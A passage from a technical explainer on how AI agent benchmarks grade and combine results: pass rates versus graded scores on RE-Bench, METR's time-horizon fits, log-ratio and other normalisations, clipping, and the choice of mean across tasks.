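| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 | 0.61 |
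| o3 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

On HCAST, newer models improve on older ones fairly steadily, but on RE-Bench nearly all of them have pass rates close to zero until OpenAI's o4-mini and o3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a lower pass rate than the model it replaced (0.04 compared with 0.11), but with some 56 attempts each, that is about two passes compared with six, a difference that could easily be chance.

A model can also make real progress while passing no tasks. DeepSeek-V3 never passed a RE-Bench task in METR's public run logs, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page summarises. But METR found that with eight hours per task, the model's graded score matched that of a human expert at the 24th percentile. The weaker experts would mostly have failed the tasks too. Part of the difference between the pass rate and the graded score comes from extra attempts, because METR's graded score kept the best of 16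 short runs.

The two sources disagree on o3's pass rate, which is 0.19 in Stanford AIMS Lab's summary rather than 0.40. The summary also has a lower rate for o4-mini, 0.18 rather than 0.27. The sources agree closely on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, and neither explains the differences. METR may have used different runs or changed which runs it accepted. With either figure, o3 passed at least five times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some later models have far higher rates, up to 0.97 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

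When METR first tested o3, the model did poorly on its chart of average graded scores on RE-Bench but came first on its chart of task lengths. A reader asked how both could be true in a forum thread, *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*. Another replied that the RE-Bench chart covered only five tasks and the other almost 200, so the poor result might not mean much. That is probably a large part of the answer, but the two charts also use different kinds of grading, which alone can change how agents rank.

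### How the two measures can disagree about the same agents

Suppose two agents each attempt a task many times, and a run passes if it reaches the expert's reference score of 1. The steady agent scores 0.9 every time. The erratic agent scores 1.1 in half its attempts and 0 in the rest, perhaps because its more ambitious code often crashes.

The steady agent has a mean score of 0.9 and a pass rate of 0%, while the erratic agent has a mean of 0.55 and a pass rate of 50%. The steady agent is therefore clearly ahead by mean score but last by pass rate. Both measures accurately summarize the same runs, but the mean includes scores below the passing threshold, such as the steady agent's 0.9, while the pass rate doesn't show that the erratic agent's failures are total.

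The order depends on where the threshold is.

| Threshold | Steady agent passes | Erratic agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 (average of the human runs) | 100% | 50% |
| 0.80 (METR's earlier flat rule) | 100% | 50% |
| 1.00 (expert's reference) | 0% | 50% |
| 1.20 | 0% | 0% |

With METR's thresholds, the steady agent would come first by either measure. The ranking reverses only if the threshold is above 0.9 and no higher than 1.1. A reader who sees only the pass rates can't tell which side of such a threshold the agents were on. At 1.2 the two agents tie, as most of the early models did on RE-Bench.

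More attempts can reverse the order even without a threshold. If each agent gets two tries and the better one counts, the steady agent still scores 0.9, and the erratic agent averages 0.825 because there is a three-in-four chance that at least one of its tries works. With three tries, the erratic agent's average rises to 0.96, above the steady agent's score. Best-of-k scores can rank agents differently from single-run averages because taking the best of several runs favors agents whose results vary more.

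### From passes to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues needed passes and failures because they wanted to express an agent's ability as a length of time. An agent's 50% *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. They estimate it by fitting this formula to the agent's results on all 170 tasks:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h_{\text{agent}} - \log t_{\text{task}})\cdot \beta_{\text{agent}}\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

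The time people need for a task, $t_{\text{task}}$, is the geometric mean of the successful human runs for most tasks and always eight hours for RE-Bench. The fitting procedure finds the values of $h_{\text{agent}}$ and $\beta_{\text{agent}}$ that best fit the agent's passes and failures. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. When $t_{\text{task}}$ equals $h_{\text{agent}}$, the logarithms cancel and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h_{\text{agent}}$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta_{\text{agent}}$ controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

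The study gives o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. It also finds that the tasks on which models succeed 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those on which they succeed half the time. If the factor for o3 is five, then $\beta$ is about 0.86 with natural logarithms. Putting eight hours into the formula gives

$$\sigma\big(0.86 \times (\ln 110 - \ln 480)\big) \approx 0.22$$

so the curve predicts that o3 should pass about 22% of eight-hour tasks. That is well under the 40% in the study's own results and slightly over the 19% in Stanford AIMS Lab's summary. The first version of the study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about 50 minutes. With the same slope it should pass about 12% of eight-hour tasks, but on RE-Bench it managed only 4%. Human time is a useful guide to difficulty, though evidently not a precise one.

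Setting the RE-Bench threshold at the human average suits this method rather well. About half of the experts' runs would pass after eight hours, so an agent that passes half the time on these tasks has roughly matched the experts. The same isn't true of the whole collection of tasks. Kwa and colleagues computed a time horizon of only about an hour and a half for the people they had recruited, who could spend up to eight hours on a task. They regard this figure as artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early on tasks where they expected to earn little.

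### The same analysis with uncut scores

Kwa and colleagues also repeated the analysis by fitting the curve to the graded scores instead of converting them to pass or fail. The 50% point was then the task length at which the agent's average score is 0.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was nearly two hours under this method, more than double the 50 minutes from pass-or-fail grading. The comparison is approximate because they used a slightly different version of the data, but that difference alone could hardly explain such a large gap.

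They think scores without a pass-or-fail cutoff capture more signal from the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, and the pass rates above show why. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about twice in some 56 attempts, and pass-or-fail grading treats all the other attempts as equal failures, however close they came. An analysis of the full scores includes those differences, so it can detect that a model is getting closer long before it passes.

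Despite this, Kwa and colleagues kept pass-or-fail grading for their main result, because the uncut version overstates the horizons of recent models. On most tasks, an average score of 0.5 is easier to reach than a 50% chance of matching a human. For example, an agent might score exactly 0.5 every time on an eight-hour task where the average expert scores 0.64. Its pass rate would be 0%, so pass-or-fail grading would place its horizon well below eight hours. With uncut scores, the formula would treat its average of 0.5 as a 50% success rate, which would suggest a horizon of eight hours.

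The error also grows with task length. Most short tasks in the collection are already pass or fail, so converting graded scores to pass or fail changes little for older models that could do only short tasks. Long tasks more often have graded scores, and only recent models get far enough on them to earn partial credit. Keeping the graded scores therefore raises the newest models' results most, and Kwa and colleagues warn that it probably exaggerates how fast horizons have grown. Under both methods, they find that o3's horizon is longer than the trend since 2019 would predict.

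METR's current series, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, uses more tasks but the same method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. It notes that choices in the analysis matter more as agents approach the limits of the task collection. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the choice between cut and uncut scores had already made a much larger difference than this correction did.

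## How can results in different units be put on one scale?

RE-Bench uses a linear scale on which the starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. Designers of other benchmarks choose different reference points, and some use a nonlinear scale. If the worst known accuracy on a task is 0.50 and the best is 0.99, an agent with an accuracy of 0.90 can score 0.82, 0.41 or less than 0.001, depending on the formula.

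### A straight line to a ceiling

The straight line comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers used it to compare programs that play Atari video games with human players. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, apply it to 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft. Instead of an expert's result, they put a ceiling at 1, an estimate of what current technology can attain:

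$$s = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{r-b}{c-b}\right)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the agent's result as the grader measures it, $b$ is the result of the starting solution and $c$ is the ceiling. If the starting solution solves 20% of a set of chess puzzles and the agent's version solves 60%, the agent scores (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 0.5. Scores are cut off at 0, so an agent that makes the solution worse scores the same as one that leaves it alone.

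The tasks are too varied for one way of setting the ceiling, so Cole and colleagues use five.

| Kind of ceiling | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 6 | Every chess puzzle solved |
| Estimated engineering bound | 6 | 95% of the way to a hardware limit, for graphics-processor code |
| Best known result plus a margin | 4 | A concrete cost 0.37% below the best known design |
| Result of a model or reference solution | 8 | Most forecasting tasks |
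| Target chosen by the task's authors | 2 | – |

The same score can therefore mean different things on different tasks. Suppose a building's concrete costs 100 in the starting design and 80 in the best known one. A ceiling 0.37% below the best known cost is 79.7, so if the score is linear in cost, an agent that matches the best known design scores 0.985. On the chess task, the ceiling is a perfect result, and the best model anyone could train within the task's limits might score far lower. Cole and colleagues warn that agents may be unable to reach some ceilings and may exceed others. They say the scores compare the remaining room for improvement only roughly and are not percentages of human capability.

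Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, avoid estimated ceilings by using the perfect value of each metric, such as a success rate of 1. In their 10 tasks, the agent rewrites the algorithm that a research project uses to train or modify a model. A model that has learned nothing scores 0, the project's original algorithm scores 0.1 and perfection scores 1, with straight lines in between:

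$$s = \begin{cases} 0.1\,\dfrac{x-x_0}{x_b-x_0} & \text{if } x \text{ is no better than } x_b \\[2ex] 0.1+0.9\,\dfrac{x-x_b}{x^*-x_b} & \text{if } x \text{ is better} \end{cases}$$

The three fixed points are the uninformative model $x_0$, the original algorithm $x_b$ and the perfect value $x^*$. A score above 0.1 means the agent improved on the original algorithm, and an agent that falls just short of it still earns some credit. But a gain and a loss of the same size can change the score by very different amounts. If the original algorithm has a success rate of 0.95, an agent that reaches 0.96 adds 0.18 to its score, while one that falls to 0.94 loses only about 0.001.

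A straight-line score also depends on the unit. In one of these tasks, the agent removes weights from a language model to make it smaller, and the grader computes the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The original algorithm gives a perplexity of 53.4, an agent's submission might give 16.2, and perfection is 1. The submission has covered 37.2 of the 52.4 points to perfection, or 71%. But perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, another standard measure. The same submission lowers cross-entropy from 3.98 to 2.79, which is only 30% of the way to the perfect value of zero.

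Chi and colleagues call 30% the correct figure and score the submission at 0.37 rather than 0.74, for consistency with another of their tasks, which measures likelihood on the logarithmic scale. The top of the scale is unattainable in either unit, because a perplexity of 1 would mean predicting every word of ordinary text with certainty.

### The gap to the best published result

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *NatureBench*, do without a baseline. They built 90 tasks from papers in Nature-family journals and score an agent by its relative distance from the result that the paper reports:

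$$g = \pm\,\frac{m-m_{\text{best}}}{|m_{\text{best}}|}$$

The sign is positive for metrics where higher is better and negative for errors. A score of 0 means the agent's result matches the paper's. If the published method has an error of 0.20 and the agent's method has an error of 0.15, the agent scores 0.25 because its error is 25% lower.

The formula can give extreme scores when the published result is close to zero. Suppose the published method mislabels 0.1% of the examples and the agent's method mislabels 1%. The agent's result scores −9 if measured as an error, but only −0.009 if measured as an accuracy (0.99 against 0.999). A high published accuracy also leaves little room for improvement. Wang and colleagues count an agent as surpassing the published result only if its score is above 0.1, but even a perfect result scores less than that when the published accuracy is above about 0.91.

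Runs without a valid submission score −1. When the metric is accuracy, this is the same score as getting everything wrong, which is reasonable. But when the metric is an error, an agent whose error is more than twice the published one scores below −1, so it would have done better to submit nothing. An error three times the published one, for example, scores −2.

The twelve models that Wang and colleagues tested had mean scores between −11.76 and −2.02, so an agent that submitted nothing on any task would have scored higher on average than any of them. Claude Opus 4.7, which matched the published result on more tasks than any other model, had a median of −0.007 but a mean of −4.54. Wang and colleagues checked the tasks with extreme scores, found no errors in them and traced the scores to the formula. They therefore rank models by the share of tasks on which they match or surpass the published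 result, which is a return to pass-or-fail grading, and report the mean only for completeness.

### Distance to a perfect result

An accuracy of 0.99 means a tenth as many errors as an accuracy of 0.90, but on a straight line from 0.50 to 0.99, the step between them is worth only 0.18. Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026), in *AIRS-Bench*, a set of 20 tasks from machine-learning papers, argue that each tenfold cut in the distance to a perfect result should count equally. They call this the "march of 9s", a phrase popularised by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and use a logarithm:

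$$s = \frac{\phi(x)-\phi(x_{\text{worst}})}{\phi(x_{\text{best}})-\phi(x_{\text{worst}})}, \qquad \phi(x) = -\log_{10}|x-x_{\text{opt}}|$$

The optimum $x_{\text{opt}}$ is 1 for an accuracy and 0 for an error. The best published result scores 1, and the worst result that any agent produced in any run scores 0. With a worst accuracy of 0.50 and a best of 0.99, the distances to the optimum are 0.5 and 0.01, so $\phi$ is 0.30 and 2. An agent with an accuracy of 0.90 has a distance of 0.1 and a $\phi$ of 1, which gives

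$$\frac{1-0.30}{2-0.30} \approx 0.41$$

compared with 0.82 on a straight line. An agent that went past the published result to 0.999 would score 1.59, compared with 1.02.

This makes progress near the top visible, but it can also magnify noise there. On a test set of 1,000 examples, one more correct answer could raise an agent's accuracy from 0.998 to 0.999 and add 0.18 to its score. An agent that got everything right would have an infinite score, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

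The zero point also depends on which agents took part. If an agent with an accuracy of 0.10 joined the study, the score of the agent with 0.90 accuracy would rise from 0.41 to 0.49, though its accuracy had not changed. Failed runs score 0, the same as the worst valid run, so they never score higher than a working submission.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used this formula to measure the effect of an improvement to an agent. The agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.729, which on the example task would be a rise in accuracy from about 96.6% to 97.1%. Scores from different studies can be safely compared only if the studies use the same worst result.

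### Putting the best human method at one half

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, wanted scores that leave room above the best human result but can't grow without limit. Each of their 140 tasks asks an agent to improve one component of a machine-learning system, and comes with at least three methods that people designed. The worst of these methods scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. For a metric with a maximum, such as accuracy, the formula is a power:

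$$s = \left(\frac{x-x_{\text{worst}}}{x_{\text{max}}-x_{\text{worst}}}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\log 0.5}{\log\left(\dfrac{x_{\text{best}}-x_{\text{worst}}}{x_{\text{max}}-x_{\text{worst}}}\right)}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ is the value that makes the best human method score 0.5. If the human methods range in accuracy from 0.50 to 0.90, the best is 80% of the way from the worst to a perfect 1.0, and $\gamma$ is about 3.1. An agent with an accuracy of 0.95 then scores 0.72. One with 0.70, halfway between the worst and best human methods, scores only 0.06.

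The curve becomes much steeper when the best human method is nearly perfect. With a best accuracy of 0.99, $\gamma$ is about 34. The table compares the formulas on that task, using 0.50 as the worst result where a formula needs one.

| Formula | Accuracy 0.90 | Accuracy 0.99 | Accuracy 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from worst to best | 0.82 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Relative gap to the best (NatureBench) | −0.09 | 0 | 0.01 |
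| Log distance to the optimum (AIRS-Bench) | 0.41 | 1 | 1.59 |
| Best human method at 0.5 (MLS-Bench) | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.93 |

On the straight line, an agent gets most of its credit for reaching 0.90 and almost none for cutting the remaining errors, whereas the MLS-Bench formula gives nearly all the credit for improvement beyond 0.90. The formula suits a benchmark meant to show whether agents can beat human methods, but it would be poor for tracking the progress of weak agents, because their scores would all be close to zero.

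Some metrics, such as a speed or a game score, have no maximum. For these, Lyu and colleagues use an S-shaped curve. If $d$ is the agent's position on the straight line from the worst human method to the best, their formula simplifies to

$$s = \frac{3^d-1}{3^d+1}$$

An agent that matches the best human method has $d = 1$ and scores 0.5. An agent with twice that improvement scores 0.8, and one with three times that improvement scores 0.93. The score approaches 1 but never reaches it, so one extreme result can't distort an average, but differences between very strong agents become very small.

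### Rank among human competitors

A rank gets rid of the choice of unit, because the order of the entries is the same whether the metric is an accuracy or an error, and seconds or speed. Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-Dojo*, a collection of more than 200 Kaggle competitions, score agents by HumanRank:

$$s = 1-\frac{p}{N}$$

where $p$ is the agent's place among $N$ entries on the human leaderboard. In a field of 1,500, 150th place scores 0.90. Qiang and colleagues compute this for Kaggle's public and private leaderboards separately and take the average, so an agent in 300th place on the public one and 150th on the private one would score 0.85.

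Hambardzumyan and colleagues calculate the percentile as $(N-p)/(N-1)$, expressed as a percentage. Last place gets 0 under both this formula and HumanRank, and the two differ most for first place. First place always gets a percentile of 100%, but in a field of 50 its HumanRank is 0.98.

Qiang and colleagues preferred ranks to medals because they also wanted to train agents with the score, and training works better when small improvements earn credit. An improvement that overtakes nobody leaves HumanRank unchanged, although they argue that a better raw metric always raises it. On a crowded leaderboard, as in the toxic-comments competition, a tiny improvement can overtake hundreds of entries. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its training method raised HumanRank by up to 32.4%. This is a gain in leaderboard position,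 so the gain in the raw metrics could be much larger or smaller.

An agent also can't rise above first place. In the earlier example, an expert cut a program's running time from 100 seconds to 20. If that were the best time on a human leaderboard, an agent that got it down to 19 seconds and one that got it down to 5 would both rank first.

A saved human leaderboard at least stays the same from one study to the next, whereas an agent's rank among other agents depends on which agents are included. Dong and colleagues tried percentiles within a group of models on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which solutions earn points, and found that adding or removing models reversed the order of up to a third of the pairs of models. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research agents, has the same weakness in one of its two measures, a win rate defined as the average share of rival agents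 that an agent beats.

### The logarithm of a ratio

The agents in the running-time example produced programs that ran in 19, 5 and 21 seconds. All the scores below are on a scale where the original program gets 0 and the expert's gets 1.

| Agent | Running time | Straight line in seconds | Straight line in speed | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 s | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| B | 5 s | 1.19 | 4.75 | 1.86 |
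| C | 21 s | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

B saved 95 seconds and the expert saved 80, which gives 95/80, or 1.19. Measured by speed, B went from 1× to 20× and the expert from 1× to 5×, which gives 19/4, or 4.75. An evaluator can make B look slightly better than the expert or almost five times as good just by choosing the unit. In seconds, even a program that finished instantly would score only 1.25, while scores based on speed have no upper limit.

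Dong and colleagues derive the last column from two requirements for scoring a positive quantity $J$, such as a running time. The first is that the score must not depend on the unit. Changing from seconds to minutes divides the agent's time and the baseline's by the same number, so a score that depends only on their ratio, $x = J/J_{\text{base}}$, stays the same.

The second demand is that successive gains must add. If one change makes a program twice as fast and another makes the result five times as fast, the program is now ten times as fast. The credit for a tenfold speedup should then equal the credit for a doubling plus the credit for a fivefold speedup. In general,

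$$f(xy) = f(x)+f(y)$$

Putting $x = y = 1$ into this equation gives $f(1) = 0$, so no change earns no credit. Putting in $x = y = 2$ gives $f(4) = 2f(2)$, and another doubling gives $f(8) = 3f(2)$, so every doubling earns the same amount. The only continuous functions that behave like this are multiples of the logarithm, $f(x) = k\log x$. Choosing $k$ so that the reference scores 1 gives the *log-ratio*:

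$$s = \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}$$

Switching from time to speed inverts each ratio, which changes the sign of both logarithms. The two sign changes cancel, so B scores log 20 / log 5, or 1.86, in either unit. RE-Bench uses the same scale for its speed tasks.

The second demand is the main reason to choose the log-ratio over a straight line in seconds, because the straight line also gives the same score in minutes. It is also easier to dispute. Someone who pays for computing by the second saves ten times as much when a program goes from 100 seconds to 50 as when it goes from 10 to 5, though both are doublings in speed. The straight line is the better measure for that person. The log-ratio is a sensible default when nobody knows how people will use the program.

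The log-ratio also needs a natural zero, a point where none of the quantity is left. Running time has one, but temperature in degrees Celsius doesn't, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. Many Kaggle metrics also lack a natural zero. Some can be negative, which leaves the logarithm undefined, and others give 0.5 for random guessing.

Accuracy is a less obvious case because it can be measured from either of two zeros, no correct answers or no errors. In the example with a worst accuracy of 0.50 and a best of 0.99, the agent with 0.90 has a log-ratio of 0.86 if $J$ is the accuracy and 0.41 if $J$ is the error rate. The second figure is the agent's score on AIRS-Bench, whose formula is the log-ratio of distances to the optimum.

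Dong and colleagues recommend a linear scale for metrics with no natural zero, and used one when they rescored MLE-bench with the median human submission as the baseline. This is probably the best option, but the score again depends on how the metric is expressed. The log-ratio also can't be used when the baseline is zero, because it divides by the baseline. For a benchmark where they set the baseline at a speedup of zero, they used $\log_2(1+\text{speedup})$, which avoids the division but doesn't exactly satisfy the second demand.

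### What the choice of reference does

Within a task, changing the reference multiplies every log-ratio by the same number, so B's score is always about 1.9 times C's. But the size of the scores depends on the reference, and so does how much the task counts in an average with other tasks.

| Speedup of the reference | Agent C (4.8×) | Agent B (20×) |
|---|---|---|
| 25× | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 5× | 0.97 | 1.86 |
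| 2× | 2.25 | 4.32 |
| 1.1× | 16.4 | 31.4 |

The scores in the last row are extreme because the reference is so close to the baseline that the denominator, the logarithm of 1.1, is nearly zero. Linear scaling has the same weakness. If the baseline accuracy is 0.900 and the reference is 0.901, an agent with an accuracy of 0.910 scores 10.

The most extreme case that Dong and colleagues found was in SWE-fficiency, where the expert on one task had made the program only 1.001 times as fast. With that reference, a timing error of half a percent in the agent's favour would be worth a score of 5. They calculate that this task alone would have made up a third of the total score on the benchmark. Their remedy is to clip scores at 3 and at 0:

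$$s = G\cdot\min\left(3,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}\right)\right)$$

$G$ is 1 if the submission passes the validity check and 0 if it doesn't. With the clip, no task can add more than $3/n$ to an average over $n$ tasks. Dong and colleagues describe the value of 3 as a convention. On ALE-Bench, the clip at 3 affected only 4% of runs, and the models' scores agreed with the human contest rating about as well with a clip at 2 or with none.

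Clipping limits how much a weak reference can distort scores, but it doesn't fix the reference. An agent has to make the program 125 times as fast to reach the maximum score of 3 when the reference speedup is fivefold, but only 1.73 times as fast when it is 1.2×. Any program faster than that scores no higher. In the last row of the table, B and C would both score 3, although B's program is four times as fast as C's. Dong and colleagues therefore treat frequent clipping as a sign that the reference needs replacing. They also leave out tasks where the reference barely beats the baseline. For SWE-fficiency, they required an expert speedup of at least 1.2, which left 430 of the 498 tasks.

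*AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune the settings of a training run, scales scores linearly and clips them to a tighter range, from −1 to 1, also to reduce the influence of tasks with a small gap between baseline and reference. The clip limits how much extreme scores in either direction can move the average, but it also removes any extra credit for beating the reference.

*FML-bench* avoids small denominators. Its main score is the improvement over the baseline divided by the metric's whole theoretical range, with any decline counted as 0. An agent that raises an accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 scores 0.05, and so does one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.55. This keeps scores from becoming huge, but a task with a high baseline hardly counts, since even a perfect agent could score only 0.10 from a baseline of 0.90. Metrics with no worst value, such as many error measures, need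 a special rule.

A reference score can be wrong as well as weak, because published results may come from different hardware or a slightly different test. Some designers therefore measure their own reference scores. Chi and colleagues run each project's original algorithm under the same conditions as the agent's version, and Lyu and colleagues reject a task if their copy of a human method doesn't reproduce its published performance.

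Wang and colleagues, who rely on published figures, gave two models the original papers and asked them to reproduce the methods. One model came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on 30 of the 90 tasks, and the other did so on 21. On the 16 tasks where both succeeded, the scores were close to 0 (median −0.0026), which Wang and colleagues take as confirmation that the references are accurate. This is reassuring about those 16 tasks, but the models had to at least come close to the published figure to count as successful, so the test provides little evidence about the other 74.

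Even an accurate reference can go out of date. Lupidi and colleagues' scale uses the best result published by the time the benchmark appeared, so a score above 1 may not beat the current record. Dong and colleagues recommend freezing each reference and recording its date, so that scores from different years remain comparable. For running times, they keep the reference program rather than its time and rerun it on the same machine as the agent's program, because a new machine could speed up both programs.

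## How should scores be combined across tasks, and how certain is the result?

Once every task has a normalised score, a benchmark needs a rule for combining them into one. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, and a score of 1 on each matches the expert's solution. Agent X scores 0.9 on all three, and agent Y scores 0.3, 0.3 and 2.5.

| Rule | Agent X | Agent Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.90 | 1.03 | Y |
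| Tasks passed at a threshold of 1 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Y |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.61 | X |
| Harmonic mean | 0.90 | 0.42 | X |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.30 | X |
| Mean with each score capped at 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 | X |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 1.33 | 1.67 | X |

X is better for someone who needs decent work on all three tasks, and Y is better for someone who cares mostly about beating the expert on at least one. The rules for combining scores differ in how far they let a good result on one task make up for a bad result on another.

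### Three kinds of mean

For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad G = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i\Big)^{1/n}, \qquad H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/s_i}$$

The arithmetic mean counts a point equally on every task. Y is 0.6 behind X on each of the first two tasks but 1.6 ahead on the third, so Y has the higher arithmetic mean. The geometric mean depends on the ratios between scores. Y's score is a third of X's on two tasks and 2.8 times X's on the other. The product of these ratios, 1/3 × 1/3 × 2.8, is about 0.31, which is below 1, so Y has the lower geometric mean. The lowest scores matter most in the harmonic mean. Y's harmonic mean could not exceed 0.45 however well it did on the third task.

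The case for the geometric mean is old in computer engineering. In *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), Fleming and Wallace argued that the arithmetic mean of normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean avoids them. The problem is easy to see in an example from Smith's reply, *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988), in which three computers run two programs that do equal amounts of work.

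| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Program 2 | 1,000 s | 100 s | 20 s |
| Total | 1,001 s | 110 s | 40 s |

If Computer 1 is the baseline, Computer 2's relative times are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so Computer 2 looks about five times as slow. Switching the baseline to Computer 2 gives Computer 1 relative times of 0.1 and 10, so Computer 1 now looks like the slower one by the same factor. The geometric mean is 1 with either baseline. Changing the baseline multiplies every computer's geometric mean by the same number, so it doesn't change their order.

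Smith accepted that the geometric mean is consistent but called it "consistently wrong". It rates Computer 1 and Computer 2 as equal, although Computer 1 takes 1,001 seconds to finish both programs and Computer 2 takes 110. The harmonic mean of their speeds reproduces this nine-to-one ratio because it is equivalent to dividing the total work by the total time. Smith advised adding up the times first and then normalising the total.

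His argument depends on the total being meaningful. The running times of two programs add up to the time somebody waits, but the sum of a classifier's accuracy and a language model's loss has no meaning. A benchmark with mixed units therefore has to normalise scores before averaging them, and the baseline problem remains.

The geometric mean also has a practical drawback, because a single zero makes the whole result zero. On RE-Bench, where the starting code scores 0, an agent that matched the expert on six tasks and made no progress on the seventh would score 0 overall. Lyu and colleagues want a similar effect within each MLS-Bench task. They test the agent's method in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and take the geometric mean of the scores so that success in one setting cannot make up for failure in another. The worst human method scores 0 on their scale,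 so an agent that merely matches it in any one setting scores 0 for the task.

Designers can also get the geometric mean's behaviour without this drawback by averaging log-ratios. If the expert's speedup is 5× on two tasks and an agent achieves 2× and 50×, its log-ratio scores are 0.43 and 2.43. Their average is 1.43, the same as for a uniform speedup of 10×, which is the geometric mean of 2 and 50. When the expert's speedup differs between tasks, the average no longer matches the geometric mean exactly, because tasks where the expert gained least count the most.

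### A few tasks can decide the average

Two tasks can account for most of an arithmetic mean, even when it covers many tasks. Dong and colleagues found this on ALE-Bench, where contest scores on one problem span four orders of magnitude. With linear scaling, the top two of the 40 tasks contributed 79% of the total score. With log-ratios, the top two contributed 11%, not far above the 5% that two equally weighted tasks would contribute.

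Reinforcement learning has had the same problem with Atari games. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, mention two programs that scored above 50 on the game James Bond, on a scale where 1 is an average human. In a mean over 55 games, that one score adds more than 0.9, nearly as much as playing every game at human level would.

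The harmonic mean has the opposite weakness, because one very low score can dominate it. SWE-fficiency scores each task by dividing the agent's speedup by the expert's, then takes the harmonic mean across tasks. If every workload were repeated until the expert's version took an hour, a score of 0.25 would mean that the agent's versions took four hours on average. But one expert made a program 249,000 times as fast, and an agent that fails on that task is treated as having left the program unchanged, which gives it a score of 1/249,000. To limit the effect of such scores, the benchmark raises any task score below 0.001 to that value. Even with this floor, an agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and got 0.001 on the last would score 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33.

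OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote code that was correct and faster than the expert's on 52% of the tasks, compared with 43% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Yet GPT-5.2 has the lower overall score, 0.148 to Claude's 0.225. The overall score is a harmonic mean over 498 tasks, so the reciprocals of GPT-5.2's task scores must sum to 498/0.148, or about 3,365. Three tasks at the minimum score would account for nearly 90% of that sum. Failures on a handful of tasks could therefore explain most of GPT-5.2's low score and why it ranks below Claude.

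When Dong and colleagues tested seven models on this benchmark, the official score put them all in one *tier*, a group of agents whose scores cannot be told apart statistically. Counting the tasks on which each model reached the expert's speedup separated the same models into four tiers. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because the count left out 68 tasks where the expert had gained little. Still, averaging can lose most of the precision of a benchmark that measures running times to within half a percent.

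### Medians, ranks and profiles

The median is the simplest protection against extreme scores, but it ignores too much information. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it does not change even when scores on nearly half the tasks are zero. On RE-Bench, an agent that scored 1 on four of the seven tasks and 0 on the other three would have a median of 1.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean* instead, which pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose agents X and Y each made four runs at each of three tasks, and neither agent's score on a given task varied between runs. Y would have eight scores of 0.3 and four of 2.5. Removing the three lowest and three highest leaves five scores of 0.3 and one of 2.5, with a mean of 0.67, so X is ahead with 0.9. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the *optimality gap*,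 the average shortfall below a score of 1. This is 1 minus the capped mean, so it gives no credit for beating the expert. That makes sense if the goal is to match the expert, but much less if the benchmark is meant to measure how far agents can surpass the expert.

Averaging each agent's rank also stops any one task from dominating, but Dolan and Moré object in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002) that it loses the size of the improvement. Ranks also depend on which other agents are in the comparison. X has a better average rank than Y because it wins two tasks out of three. Adding two weak agents, one scoring 0.2, 0.2 and 1.5 and the other 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, reverses the order without changing X's or Y's scores. Both weak agents fall between X and Y on the third task, so X drops to fourth there and its average rank becomes 2.00, while Y's stays at 1.67. Dong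 and colleagues found the same weakness in percentiles.

Dolan and Moré preferred to show the whole distribution. For a solver $s$ that takes time $t_{p,s}$ on problem $p$, they divide by the best time of any solver, and then plot the share of the $n$ problems on which the solver comes within a factor $\tau$ of the best:

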